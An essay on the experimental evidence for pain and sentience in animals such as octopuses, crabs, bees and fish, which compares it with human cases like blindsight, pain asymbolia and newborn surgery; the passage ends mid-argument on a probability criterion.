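Animals often look after an injured part of the body. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, describe an experiment in which biologists crushed one arm on each of five octopuses. All five held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later, three of them were wrapping uninjured arms around it. Uninjured octopuses did not hold or wrap their arms in these ways.

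Wound tending shows that something in the animal keeps track of where the injury is, since a general alarm reaction would be the same wherever the injury was. This need not involve the brain. A frog still wipes acid off the right spot on its skin after its brain has been disconnected from its spinal cord. Tending that changes form over several hours, as the octopuses' did, is harder to explain as a reflex of that kind.

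Another approach is to test whether a harmful event changes what an animal does later, when nothing is hurting it. Héctor Maldonado's group in Buenos Aires gave crabs electric shocks in a light chamber, and afterwards the crabs were slow to enter it. Because a stressed crab may avoid light in general, the group also gave other crabs the same shocks in a dark chamber. A day later, the crabs shocked in the light took significantly longer to enter the light chamber than those shocked in the dark. The difference must therefore come from the place that each set of crabs had learned to connect with the shocks.

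In a stricter version of this test, Magee and Elwood let shore crabs experience two shelters one at a time, with shocks in only one of them, then turned off the shocks and offered both. Of 66 crabs, 36 chose the shelter where they hadn't been shocked and 30 chose the other, which is about what chance would produce. Birch and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that crabs can't learn to avoid harm, because the crabs had to remember a shelter and recognise it in a tank that the experimenters had rearranged, which was fairly difficult.

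Avoidance learning isn't a simple reflex, since there is no shock to react to when the animal chooses, but it could still happen without feeling, because people seem to learn some simple associations unconsciously. Birch and colleagues give more weight to harder kinds of learning, such as connecting a warning with a harm that follows after a delay. Fruit flies can do that too, according to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*. If this ability is good evidence of pain in octopuses, it is also some evidence of pain in flies.

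### Painkillers

A painkiller may reduce an animal's reaction to an injury by relieving pain or by making the animal less active in general. When Barr and Elwood gave morphine to shore crabs in 2011, the crabs went limp and couldn't move their limbs normally. In *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, Barr and Elwood (2024) report a later experiment in which crabs rubbed a leg injected with acid and held it off the floor. Morphine didn't reduce either behaviour. The crabs may not have been in pain, or morphine may not relieve pain in crabs.

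Fossat and colleagues stressed crayfish with electric fields, and the animals became much less willing to enter the lit arms of a maze. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, made them willing again. Sedation alone would hardly have made them explore more. The study used 267 animals, a large sample in this field. It concerns something like anxiety rather than pain, but crayfish that felt anxiety would also be sentient.

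The most persuasive experiments let the injured animal choose whether to take a painkiller. Francis Colpaert's group offered rats a drink containing fentanyl, a strong opioid, and rats with arthritis drank more of it than healthy rats. Opioids can be pleasant in themselves, but if that were the only reason to drink, arthritis should have made no difference.

In 2000, Danbury and colleagues trained broiler chickens to tell apart two feeds of different colours, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and the lamer they were, the larger its share of their diet. Choosing a feed by its colour isn't a reflex reaction to a bad leg. A sceptic can still say that the birds learned to prefer whatever made walking easier and may not have felt pain.

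Such a choice is stronger evidence of pain with some drugs than with others. Schnell and colleagues point out that a local anaesthetic works at the wound, so an animal that seeks it may only want to stop the signals from its nociceptors. Seeking a drug that acts in the brain, perhaps on areas involved in pain, is better evidence that the animal wants to end a feeling. As with the crabs, negative results are hard to interpret. Browning and Birch cite a study in which injured bees took no more morphine than uninjured ones, but warn that there is no particular reason to expect morphine to work well in insects.

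### Crook's octopuses

In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published an experiment on pygmy octopuses that tested for both avoidance and relief. Each octopus first spent fifteen minutes exploring a tank with a chamber at either end, one spotted and one striped, and Crook noted which chamber it preferred. The next day she sedated the octopuses and injected one arm of each, using dilute acetic acid for eight of them and salt water for the other seven. Once they had recovered from the sedation, she shut them in their preferred chamber for twenty minutes. Five or six hours later, they could explore the whole tank again. The octopuses given acid now avoided the chamber they had preferred, while those given salt water kept their preferences.

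In a second experiment, octopuses again spent twenty minutes in their preferred chamber after an injection of acid. Crook then injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, at the same spot and shut them in the chamber they had liked less. These octopuses came to strongly prefer that chamber. Octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid developed no preference for the chamber where they received lidocaine, so the drug doesn't seem to be pleasant in itself.

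Crook also recorded from the nerves that run from an octopus's arms towards its brain. After an injection of acid, these nerves stayed active for more than half an hour, until lidocaine stopped the activity. Every octopus that received acid worked at the injection site with its beak for the whole twenty minutes and removed a patch of skin, which Crook had not seen after other kinds of injury.

The octopuses were injected outside both chambers and tested hours later, so a reflex doesn't explain which chamber they chose. They had to connect the pattern on a chamber's wall with the state they were in when they saw it.

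The evidence for relief is weaker, because one control group is missing. Apart from a small starting area in the middle, the octopuses had only two chambers to choose between. An octopus that had learned only to avoid the spotted chamber would spend more time in the striped one, even if it remembered no relief there. Schnell and colleagues say that Crook needed a group that received acid, then salt water instead of lidocaine, and then spent the same twenty minutes in the less preferred chamber. If those octopuses had come to like that chamber just as much, relief would not explain the result.

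### Harm against reward

In a trade-off experiment, the animal can avoid a harm only by giving up something it wants. Hermit crabs live in the empty shells of other animals and prefer some kinds to others. Elwood and Appel attached wires inside the shells and gave the crabs small electric shocks. At a constant 8 volts, 8 of 22 crabs abandoned shells of a kind they dislike, compared with 4 of 33 in a kind they prefer. In another experiment, the researchers raised the voltage step by step. On average, crabs left the disliked shells at 15.0 volts and the preferred ones at 17.7.

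These results are famous, but the statistical evidence for them is weak. The first has a p-value of 0.047, which means that if shell quality made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost one time in twenty. The second has a p-value of 0.0465 on a test that counts only differences in the expected direction. On the more usual test, which counts differences in both directions, it is 0.093, which most scientists would not call significant. The two kinds of shell also have different shapes, so the wires may have pressed closer to the crabs in the poorer shells and given them a stronger shock.

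Magee and Elwood later kept the shell constant and changed the smell of the water. Crabs that smelled a predator were more likely to stay in their shells even at 25 volts, which makes sense if they were weighing the shock against the risk of being eaten. But a strong smell of mussels, which are food, had the same effect. Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make such trade-offs.

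Elwood's case also rests on work with shore crabs that could escape bright light only by entering a shelter where they might receive a shock. *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light* (Barr and Elwood, 2024) reports that the crabs were less likely to use the shelter when the shock was strong and the light was dim. Elwood's review of this kind of work, *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (2025), notes that crustaceans shocked inside a shelter tend to leave and avoid it, while those shocked outside use shelters more. A fixed reaction to shock would not make animals avoid shelter in one case and seek it in the other.

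### The bumblebees, worked through

The best-controlled trade-off experiment here is on bumblebees. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues tested 41 foragers from eight colonies, one at a time. Each bee could drink from four feeders. Two feeders of one colour always held 40% sucrose, and two of another colour held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. At first all the feeders were at room temperature. After a break, the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C, hot enough to be harmful, and let the bees forage again.

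Bees do not withdraw by reflex every time they meet a feeder at 55 °C. Even when all four feeders held the same solution, so that the bees gained nothing by choosing a hot one, they took about 30% of their meals from the two hot feeders. Such a reflex would have kept them from drinking there, whatever the cool feeders held.

Perhaps the reflex is less reliable and drives bees off on only a fixed proportion of visits. The group with 40% sucrose everywhere shows what that proportion would be. Before the heating, these bees drank equally often from each pair. Afterwards they drank three times at the hot pair for every seven at the cool pair, so the heat was driving them off on about four visits in seven.

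Because the heat was the same for every group, a fixed reflex should also turn away four visits in seven when the cool feeders hold a weak 10% solution. Bees that took nine meals in ten from the strong feeders before the heating would now take 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, for every one at the weak feeders, which is just under eight in ten. If bees instead weigh heat against sugar, heat should put off few of them when the cool feeders are poor and many when the cool feeders are as good as the hot ones.

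Gibbons and colleagues found the second pattern, in which heat reduced drinking at the hot feeders more when the cool feeders held a better solution. The difference was statistically significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.039). A fixed reflex that cut visits to the hot feeders by four in seven would produce some of this difference, because it would lower their share of visits from 50% to 30%, but from 90% only to about 79%. The usual statistical model for such data allows for this by comparing odds instead of raw shares.

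The bees also learned which colour marked which feeders. They landed without drinking an average of 2.45 times on their first foraging trip, but only 1.09 times on their last. They were increasingly choosing a feeder before they touched it, so the decision must have drawn on memories in the brain and not just on heat sensors in the feet or mouth.

One weakness is that every bee met the cool feeders first. Bees whose alternative was poor had already learned to favour one colour strongly, and may have kept choosing it partly out of habit. Starting some bees with the heated feeders would help to rule this out.

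Weighing sugar against heat seems to require a common scale for good and bad, and some scientists think pleasure and pain exist to provide one. But a system could use such a scale without feeling anything. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, suggest checking whether an artificial system could show the same ability when there is no independent evidence that it feels. If it could, they count the ability as evidence of information processing but not as sufficient evidence of feeling. A short computer program can weigh a penalty against a reward, so such trade-offs fail this check, as most behaviour would.

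### Judgement bias

People in a bad mood tend to expect the worst, and judgement bias tests look for something similar in animals. The experimenter teaches the animals that one signal means something good and another means something bad. Then she gives some of them an unpleasant experience or a treat, and presents a signal halfway between the first two. If the animals that had the unpleasant experience respond to it as if it were the bad signal more often than the others do, she calls them pessimistic.

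Honeybees learned that one mixture of odours came with sugar and another with bitter quinine. After a vigorous shaking, they were more likely to treat an in-between mixture as the one that came with quinine. Bumblebees behaved more optimistically after an unexpected sip of sugar. Browning and Birch note that when vertebrates behave in these ways, scientists usually take it as a sign of a felt mood.

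The test rules out a direct reaction to the signal, because all the animals meet the same signal and differ only in their recent experience, but it doesn't show that mood causes their different responses. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* gives a simpler explanation for the optimistic bumblebees: the sip of sugar increased their appetite, which made them more willing to try a doubtful option. That explanation isn't specific to insects, so if it is reason enough to discount the bees as evidence of mood, the same kind of explanation has to be considered for rats.

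### The eight criteria

Each test leaves some alternative open, so researchers combine them. Birch and colleagues did this with the marker method, adapting seven criteria that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991. They replaced the criterion of opioid receptors, which suits vertebrates, with any system of chemicals that changes responses to harm in the way pain relief would. They also made the behavioural criteria stricter, so that a reflex or a general rise in sensitivity would not be enough.

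Their confidence ratings run from "very high", which leaves no room for reasonable doubt, to "no confidence". "Low" means that the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animals probably lack the trait. These are the 2021 ratings for four groups:

| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Hermit crabs and relatives | Lobsters and crayfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | very high | high | high | high |
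| 2. Brain regions that integrate information from different senses | very high | very high | very high | very high |
| 3. Nerve pathways from nociceptors to those regions | high | low | low | low |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals alter responses to harm | high | very high | low | very high |
| 5. Trade-offs between harm and reward | medium | low | medium | low |
| 6. Flexible protection of the injured part | very high | very high | high | low |
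| 7. Learning to associate things with harm or to avoid it | very high | high | low | medium |
| 8. Seeking painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | high | very low | very low | very low |
| **Criteria rated high or very high** | **7** | **5** | **3** | **3** |

Under the grading rule, the evidence of sentience is therefore "very strong" for octopuses, "strong" for true crabs and "substantial" for the other two groups. Meeting two criteria would count as "some evidence". If a group meets one or none, its sentience is "unknown", or "unlikely" if good studies have shown that the other traits are absent.

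Birch and colleagues call this a rule of thumb. They decided not to give the criteria numerical weights because the weights would be partly arbitrary. But counting the criteria weights them equally, even though the researchers think some matter more than others. They describe the eighth as compelling on its own and the first as something a creature without feelings could easily meet.

An experiment from February 2026 shows how little we can learn about feeling from the first criterion. In *Identification of molecular nociceptors in Octopus vulgaris through functional characterisation*, biologists used a nematode, a worm with about 300 nerve cells, to test octopus genes that encode damage receptors. A gene that works in the worm can help biologists learn how octopuses detect damage, but this kind of experiment doesn't test whether the detection hurts.

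The criteria may also overlap. In her foreword to the 2021 report, the psychologist Nicola Clayton wonders whether the fourth and eighth go together, since both depend on painkillers. If animals that meet one nearly always meet the other, counting both counts one fact twice. Sinmez and colleagues recommend giving more weight to results that rule out different alternatives than to several measures of the same response. On that advice, evidence that an octopus makes trade-offs and tends its wounds would together count for more than two drug experiments.

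Birch and colleagues checked the eight criteria against laboratory rats, which meet all of them, and against jellyfish and sea anemones, which don't convincingly meet any. This shows that the list isn't absurdly strict or lenient, but hardly anyone needed it to decide about these animals.

### The scores in 2026

In *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), the same team reassessed octopuses and their relatives using studies published up to 2024. Octopuses now meet six criteria instead of seven, cuttlefish six instead of four, squid five instead of four, and nautiluses still only one.

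In the 2021 report, Crook's results earned high confidence on the eighth criterion. The reassessment lowered this to medium because her experiment lacked a control group, and the evidence for octopuses dropped from "very strong" to "strong". The reviewers had judged the same experiment more strictly, without any new findings about octopus behaviour. Her experiment was the only evidence for the eighth criterion, since no one has tested it in any other cephalopod.

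The evidence for pain in cuttlefish became stronger partly because of an experiment in *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*. Schnell and colleagues divided 41 cuttlefish into small groups and injected some of them in one arm with acetic acid at one of two strengths, with or without lidocaine. They report that cuttlefish injected with acid brushed the site with their arms, while those given a sham procedure did not. This result raised confidence that cuttlefish show flexible self-protection from medium to high.

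No group was confidently judged to fail any criterion in 2021 or 2026. Groups missed points only because the evidence was too weak or didn't exist.

### The dispute over fish

Lynne Sneddon's experiments on rainbow trout were the model for much of this work, including Elwood's. The trout she injected with acid rubbed their lips, ate less, and paid less attention to signs of predators. They also became less wary of unfamiliar objects, which trout normally avoid. The usual explanation is that pain distracted them. Morphine largely restored their wariness, which is harder to explain by sedation than a decrease in rubbing would be.

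Sneddon's best-known critics are the neuroscientists Brian Key and James Rose and the fish-health specialist Ben Diggles. Some of their disagreements with her are about data. When Newby and Stevens gave trout a similar injection in 2008, they saw no rocking or rubbing, and Sneddon replied that their methods had differed from hers. Most of the experiments use trout or zebrafish. Both are teleosts, the group that includes almost all living fish, but Browning and Birch warn against extending the results to distant relatives such as sharks and lampreys. More experiments on more species could settle both points.

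There is a similar dispute about prawns. In 2008 Barr and colleagues brushed acid or caustic soda on one antenna of glass prawns, and the prawns groomed that antenna. Puri and Faulkes tried extreme acidity and alkalinity on two other kinds of shrimp and a crayfish, and recorded no grooming. Diggles and his co-authors were surprised that Birch and colleagues had relied on the grooming evidence. *The Effects of Caustic Soda and Benzocaine on Directed Grooming* describes a new experiment on the eyestalks of glass prawns, with results like those of 2008. It also argues that the critics overlooked similar reports from other species, including shore crabs that scratched at their mouths after being brushed with acetic acid. The failed replication doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because it used different species, but it does show that the behaviour may not be general.

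Key's main argument is that fish cannot feel pain because pain requires a neocortex, which they lack. Everyone agrees that fish have no neocortex, but no experiment on trout can show whether pain requires one. Even if every trout experiment came out as Sneddon hoped, Key could accept the results and still say that the fish were reacting without feeling pain.

Key's evidence comes from humans, in whom the neocortex is clearly involved in pain. But this doesn't show that pain can't be produced in another way. Similarly, octopuses can see, though their eyes are built very differently from ours. Birds are a more direct problem for him, since they have no neocortex and most scientists think they are sentient. Their brains do contain a structure with similar connections, arranged in clusters instead of layers. Key could allow that a similar structure is enough, but he would then have to say how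 similar it must be, and pain experiments on fish wouldn't settle that either.

Brain lesions don't settle whether an animal feels pain. Key and Deborah Brown discuss some lesion experiments in *Designing Brains for Pain*. Blinded octopuses can learn by touch to push away an object that comes with an electric shock. After surgeons remove the upper part of the brain, the octopuses can't learn this and keep accepting the object despite the shocks. This could be because the upper brain produces their pain, but the result fits equally well with the idea that they still feel each shock and no longer remember what came before it.

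Sneddon's side still has to explain why behaviour is good evidence of pain in a trout but not in a paramecium. Sinmez and colleagues cite a neurophysiologist, Arshavsky, who thinks that behaviour alone can never establish that an animal is conscious. Pain is hard to measure even in farm animals, though hardly anyone doubts that they feel it. In one systematic review of 20 tools for scoring pain, 13 had low or very low overall strength of evidence. Researchers mostly validate such tools by checking that observers agree and that scores differ between animals they presume to be in pain and others, so the validation already assumes that some of the animals are in pain.

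### Confirming evidence and humanlike minds

One objection to the marker method is that it finds evidence for sentience more easily than evidence against it. Researchers have offered explanations for several negative results in this field. The shore crabs failed to avoid the shelter with the shocks, they say, because the task was hard. The injured bees didn't take more morphine because morphine may not work in bees. Squid don't tend their wounds, but injury makes them more sensitive all over the body, so they may be in a general state of alarm. Each explanation is reasonable, but if researchers explain away negative results and count positive ones, an animal's score can only go up.

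Birch and colleagues marked down the hermit crab experiments, and the octopuses' score fell in 2026. They also dismissed an old claim that crabs can learn to avoid shocks without a brain, which would have undermined their seventh criterion. They had good grounds, because the experimenters had left out 40% of their data after finding no significant effect with it included.

The charge is stronger against the scoring. An animal gains points when good studies find a trait, and a lack of studies doesn't lower its score. In the 2021 report, octopuses and true crabs have the highest scores in their groups, and they are also the most studied. Penaeid shrimps, the kind people farm, meet only one criterion but have hardly been studied, so their score reflects scientists' choice of what to study more than the shrimps themselves. Birch and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they advised protecting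 all decapods, not only the well-studied ones.

They also say they found no clear failures because the British government had asked about animals that already seemed likely to be sentient. Researchers could test the method better by putting as much effort into studying animals that few people expect to feel anything. This would show how often animals without feelings score points by accident, if researchers could agree on which animals those are.

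The other objection is that the criteria describe human pain. Researchers chose them because they accompany pain in people and laboratory mammals, so an animal whose bad experiences took a different form would score poorly. Browning and Birch suspect that focusing on pain has not worked well for insects, and suggest looking at other feelings. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* makes a more general objection, using octopuses and their relatives as the example. Their nervous systems evolved independently of ours and are organised very differently, so imagining a weaker version of a human mind inside an octopus tells us little about what octopuses know or how they know it.

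The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, in *Phenomenal consciousness*, proposes looking instead for a robust sense of self, activities that animals pursue just for the sensation, and an understanding of what others feel. A crab would probably do poorly on that list, though it meets five of Birch and colleagues' eight criteria. Scientists can observe the behaviour on both lists, but the experiments on crabs could all be sound and still not show which list to use.

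## Cases where pain behaviour and felt pain come apart

People can say what they feel, so research on people, unlike experiments on animals, can check whether a particular sign of pain or fear comes with a feeling. Sometimes the sign occurs without the feeling, and sometimes a person may feel a great deal and show nothing.

### Movement without awareness

When someone steps on a tack, the signal travels up the leg to the spinal cord, which makes the leg muscles pull the foot away about a tenth of a second later. The signal takes longer to reach the brain and produce a sensation, so the foot is usually moving before it hurts. Miller (2020), in *Do Animals Feel Pain in a Morally Relevant Sense?*, uses this withdrawal reflex to warn that people who see a man snatch his hand from a hot stove wrongly assume that pain moved the hand.

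People with a complete spinal cord injury have no feeling in their legs, but a leg may still jerk away from a pinprick. Miller cites rats with severed spinal cords that still flicked their tails and pulled back their paws, and could even learn to hold a paw in the air to avoid a shock. So some learned avoidance doesn't need the brain. Crook's octopuses did something harder when they recognised a chamber by sight hours later.

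Two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of a 52-year-old man's brain and left him blind across his whole field of vision. De Gelder and her colleagues (2008) report in *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* that the patient, known as TN, walked the length of a corridor strewn with obstacles and turned to avoid them, which is far more complicated than a reflex. The obstacles included boxes and chairs, and he didn't bump into any (Scientific American, 2008). Psychologists call this ability blindsight. Experimenters usually find it by making patients guess at shapes or positions they insist they can't see, but *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of such research, notes that TN went round the obstacles without having to be made to guess.

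*Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) is a conversation between three imaginary characters. One of them, a sceptic, argues that if TN can steer round a chair without consciously seeing it, then an animal's skilful use of its senses is no evidence that the animal is conscious.

The case doesn't quite support that conclusion. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that TN used a stick outside the laboratory and needed someone to guide him. His unconscious vision got him down one corridor, but anyone who watched him for a day would have noticed that it was no substitute for sight. Some other people with blindsight report a vague awareness that isn't visual. *Functional blindsight and its diagnosis* describes a patient, JK, whose remaining conscious experiences interfered with his movements, and contrasts him with other patients,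 whom such experiences help. Extensive tests found no sign of visual awareness in TN, so he remains the sceptic's best case, but he is only one patient.

Touch is closer to pain than sight is. *Unconscious Touch Perception After Disruption of the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* discusses "numbsense", a rare result of brain damage in which people make accurate guesses about touches they can't feel. Magnetic pulses to the part of the brain that handles touch can also briefly take away a volunteer's awareness of touch in one hand, while some perception of touch remains.

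### Emotional reactions to unseen things

Suppose a frightening picture appears where a patient can't see it, and her palms sweat. She may still have felt uneasy without knowing why. So experiments showing that people were unaware of a picture don't show that they were unaware of their reaction to it. Birch thinks this possibility is hard to rule out. An unseen picture might set off activity deep in the brain that the person experiences as a feeling before it affects what she does.

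Anders, Birbaumer and colleagues (2004), in *Parietal somatosensory association cortex mediates affective blindsight*, showed partly blind patients a visual stimulus in the blind part of their visual field, then paired it with something unpleasant. After the pairing, the patients reported more negative feelings when the stimulus appeared. Activity in brain areas that represent the state of the body also rose, and it predicted both how bad the patients said they felt and how strongly they startled. The patients seem to have had an emotional response to a stimulus they didn't see.

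A second study, *When seeing outweighs feeling*, by Anders, Eippert and colleagues, examined nine such patients. According to a blog summary by Bownds (2009), threats in the blind area again produced both negative feelings and bodily changes, but the patients' feelings matched their bodily changes less closely when they could see the threat. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to infer feelings from bodily changes, since people ordinarily see what threatens them.

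The experiment usually cited on the other side is *Can you feel what you do not see?*, by Bornemann, Winkielman and van der Meer (2011). They showed 57 students photographs of faces for a hundredth or a fiftieth of a second, and immediately covered each face with another image. The students had to say whether the face had been emotional or neutral, while electrodes recorded activity in the muscles used to smile and frown. They told 19 students to attend to their own feelings and facial movements and 18 to look hard at the screen, and gave the other 20 no advice.

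The students frowned most after angry faces, less after neutral ones and least after happy ones, so their bodies were reacting. But attending to their feelings didn't help. Students told to do so were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those who looked hard and 57.1% for those given no advice. Guessing would give 50%. If the students had felt their reactions, one might expect them to use those feelings and do better.

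This inference has two problems. Only 4 of the 19 students said afterwards that they had used their feelings or facial movements, and the muscle movements gave them little information about the faces. When Bornemann and colleagues tried to identify the faces from the frown recordings alone, using a simple rule, they were right 51.6% of the time. A student who sensed her own frowns perfectly and followed that rule would have done worse than students were already doing by looking. The experiment was therefore very unlikely to find a benefit, so its failure to find one is weak evidence about whether the students felt anything. Bornemann and colleagues are cautious about this, and suggest repeating the test with people trained to notice their own reactions, such as experienced meditators.

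An earlier experiment by Winkielman and others gives better evidence for unfelt reactions. They flashed happy and angry faces too briefly for people to notice, and the faces changed how much people drank of an unfamiliar beverage but not how they rated their own mood. An experiment by Lapate and colleagues suggests that awareness can even weaken the influence of a bodily reaction. People whose skin responded more strongly to fearful faces liked neutral faces less, but only when the researchers had prevented them from seeing the fearful ones.

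People therefore probably have some emotional reactions that they don't feel, though they feel others without seeing what caused them. None of these experiments used anything like an injury, and a photograph shown for a fiftieth of a second is a very mild threat.

### LeDoux's two systems

LeDoux, the neuroscientist whose work Dawkins relies on, spent decades studying how rats learn to react to danger. Much of this research concerned the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain that became famous as the "fear centre", a name LeDoux thinks is a mistake. In *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety*, LeDoux and Pine (2016) propose that a threat sets off two largely separate processes. One runs mainly through the amygdala and other structures below the cortex, and produces freezing, flight, sweating and a racing heart. The other runs through parts of the cortex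 that also handle attention and working memory, and produces the feeling of fear. The processes influence each other, as when a person notices her racing heart, but the feeling doesn't cause the heart to race.

LeDoux and Pine give four kinds of evidence. People's reports of fear don't match their behaviour and bodily reactions well. Patients with damage to the amygdala can still feel fear, panic and pain. Threats that people don't notice still activate the amygdala and trigger bodily reactions, but people report no fear. The same happens in patients with blindsight.

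LeDoux and Pine also have a practical argument. Drug companies test possible treatments for anxiety on rodents, which avoid bright, open spaces. If a drug makes the animals venture out, it becomes a candidate for use in people. LeDoux and Pine say the resulting drugs have been inconsistent at reducing the anxiety patients report, as one would expect if the rodents' behaviour and the patients' feelings come from different circuits. A similar test found that an anti-anxiety drug made stressed crayfish enter the lit arms of a maze. If LeDoux and Pine are right, the drug may have changed only how the crayfish defend themselves, and the result may not be evidence of anxiety.

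Fanselow and Pennington (2018), in *A return to the psychiatric dark ages with a two-system framework*, defend the older view that one system produces the behaviour, the bodily changes and the feeling together. They discuss S.M., a patient who had lost both amygdalas. When researchers showed her live snakes and spiders and took her through a haunted house, she didn't behave fearfully and reported no more than minimal fear. The patients who still felt fear after such damage also still had the bodily reactions, so they aren't cases of fear felt without those reactions.

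They suggest that unseen threats can cause bodily reactions without fear because feelings need a stronger signal than bodily reactions do. On this view, a faint threat makes someone sweat, and a serious one also makes her feel afraid. They know of no case in which someone felt afraid without any bodily reaction or fearful behaviour, though such cases should be possible if separate systems produced feelings and reactions.

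This disagreement greatly affects what we can infer about animals' feelings from their behaviour. On Fanselow and Pennington's account, an animal's faint reactions may be unconscious, but a strong and prolonged reaction to an injury is good evidence of feeling, at least in mammals with the same system. On LeDoux's account, even a violent reaction may show only that the defensive circuits are working. The experiments on unseen faces can't decide between the accounts, because both predict that a very weak threat will produce reactions without feelings.

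The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp defended a third position, that deep brain structures produce felt emotions in animals without the cortex. *Affect before diagnosis* is sympathetic to this view but concedes that nobody can demonstrate it.

In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), LeDoux says he is comfortable with the view that some animals probably have conscious experiences, though not the same ones as humans. But he objects to treating defensive behaviour as proof of consciousness. He also claims that people report no feelings in response to unseen emotional images "even when pressed", citing Bornemann and colleagues. Their experiment, however, asked students to identify faces, not to report what they felt.

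### Pain that does not bother the patient

Patients with pain asymbolia, which can follow brain damage or surgery, say they are in pain and can tell a doctor where it is and how strong, but it doesn't bother them. Miller cites a patient who called the pain "agonizing" but didn't mind it. DeGrazia's definition requires pain to be unpleasant, so by that definition this isn't pain. Whatever people call it, a surgeon who caused it would do much less wrong than one who caused ordinary pain.

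The condition suggests that the brain processes a pain's location and its unpleasantness partly separately. An experiment on rats also suggests this. Rats prefer the dark, but when researchers made their paws sensitive and prodded them in the dark half of a box, they moved to the lighted half. Rats with damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, which many scientists link to the unpleasantness of pain, went back into the dark despite the prodding. If that area makes pain unpleasant in rats, as it seems to in humans, then undamaged rats suffer.

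Miller thinks the evidence is too confused to support this. Surgeons have cut the area to treat pain, and many patients did not improve. One patient lost nearly all of it on both sides and still found pain unpleasant. So the area may not be necessary for people to find pain unpleasant, and nobody has shown that activity there is sufficient. He also doesn't conclude that rats have pain asymbolia, because patients with the condition show much less pain behaviour than other people, and ordinary rats show plenty.

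Miller also asks whether pain matters if the patient won't remember it. Suppose one drug left a patient awake during an operation but erased her memory of it, while another kept her from moving. She would be in pain but look calm to everyone watching. Miller doubts that she would have much to complain of afterwards. He may be right, but few patients would accept the arrangement beforehand.

### People who cannot respond

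After severe brain injuries, some patients open their eyes, sleep and wake, but never respond to anyone. Doctors used to assume that all of them were unconscious. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues put one such patient, a young woman injured in a road accident, in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis. An area involved in planning movement became active. When they asked her to imagine walking through her home, areas involved in navigation became active instead. Healthy volunteers given the same instructions showed the same patterns.

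In the largest study of this kind, Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) tested 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres, using brain scans, recordings of electrical activity from the scalp, or both. Of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands, 60 (25%) followed the instructions in their heads. But of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, only 43 (38%) showed it in their brain activity, so a patient who fails the test may still be conscious.

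The test shows that a patient understands an instruction and keeps following it, and most researchers infer from this that she is conscious. It doesn't show whether she is in pain, but researchers can sometimes ask her. In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian who had been unresponsive for more than a decade after a car crash, whether he was in pain. He answered no, using a code in which he imagined one activity for yes and another for no.

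Doctors could draw these conclusions without an agreed theory of consciousness. They relied on existing knowledge of healthy people, who have similar brains and can say what they are doing when a particular area becomes active. The method also needs a patient who understands language, so researchers can't use it on a crab or a baby.

### Newborn babies

Until the 1980s, surgeons in many hospitals operated on newborns with little pain relief. One common method combined nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, with curare, which paralyses the muscles but doesn't relieve pain. A baby on curare can't cry or struggle. Many doctors thought a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, and many feared stronger anaesthetics would kill fragile babies.

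In 1985 a premature baby in Washington, Jeffrey Lawson, had heart surgery under a paralysing drug without pain relief, and died some weeks later. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned of this and told the newspapers. Around the same time, the paediatrician Kanwaljeet Anand and his colleagues in Oxford were running a randomised trial on 16 premature babies who needed a heart operation. All received nitrous oxide and the paralysing drug curare, and eight also received the painkiller fentanyl. The trial, published in *The Lancet* in 1987, found that stress hormones rose much more in the babies without fentanyl. Those babies also had more trouble with their circulation and metabolism after the operation.

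In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to use the same criteria for anaesthetising newborns as for older patients, and not to withhold anaesthesia merely because of a baby's age or the supposed immaturity of its cortex. In 1992 Anand and Paul Hickey published a trial of 45 newborns having heart surgery. Four of the 15 who received lighter anaesthesia died, compared with none of the 30 who received high doses of an opioid.

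No theory of consciousness changed during these years. When Purcell-Jones and colleagues surveyed British paediatric anaesthetists in 1988, most already believed that newborns feel pain, though few routinely prescribed opioids after surgery. The trials changed the argument about safety. Doctors had withheld pain relief partly to protect babies, and the trials provided evidence that withholding it harmed them. Public anger over the Lawson case also helped change practice, though that anger did depend on the belief that Jeffrey had suffered.

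This history supports the claim that people can agree on treatment before they understand consciousness, but agreement was unusually easy in this case. Stress hormones and death rates measure functional welfare, and a surgeon who was sure that newborns felt nothing still had a good reason to use fentanyl, because he wanted his patients to live. Dawkins's farmer has a similar reason to look after his hens, but a restaurant has no such reason to spare a lobster.

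Any comparison with animals should also include the harm caused by doctors' old doubts about newborn pain. Those doubts seemed rigorous because they rested on real differences between newborn and adult brains, but they led doctors to operate on babies who were awake and paralysed. Miller asks why people should take seriously those who doubt that newborns feel pain but not those who doubt that animals do. One could equally ask whether doubts about animal pain deserve any more trust than the doubts about newborn pain did.

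### Whether pain behaviour is evidence of pain

Miller believes that animals feel pain. His complaint is that the usual reasons for thinking so are poor, and his main argument concerns probability. Let B be the observation that an animal shows pain behaviour, and F the hypothesis that it feels pain. B is evidence for F only if B is more likely when F is true than when it is false:

P(B | F) > P(B | not F)

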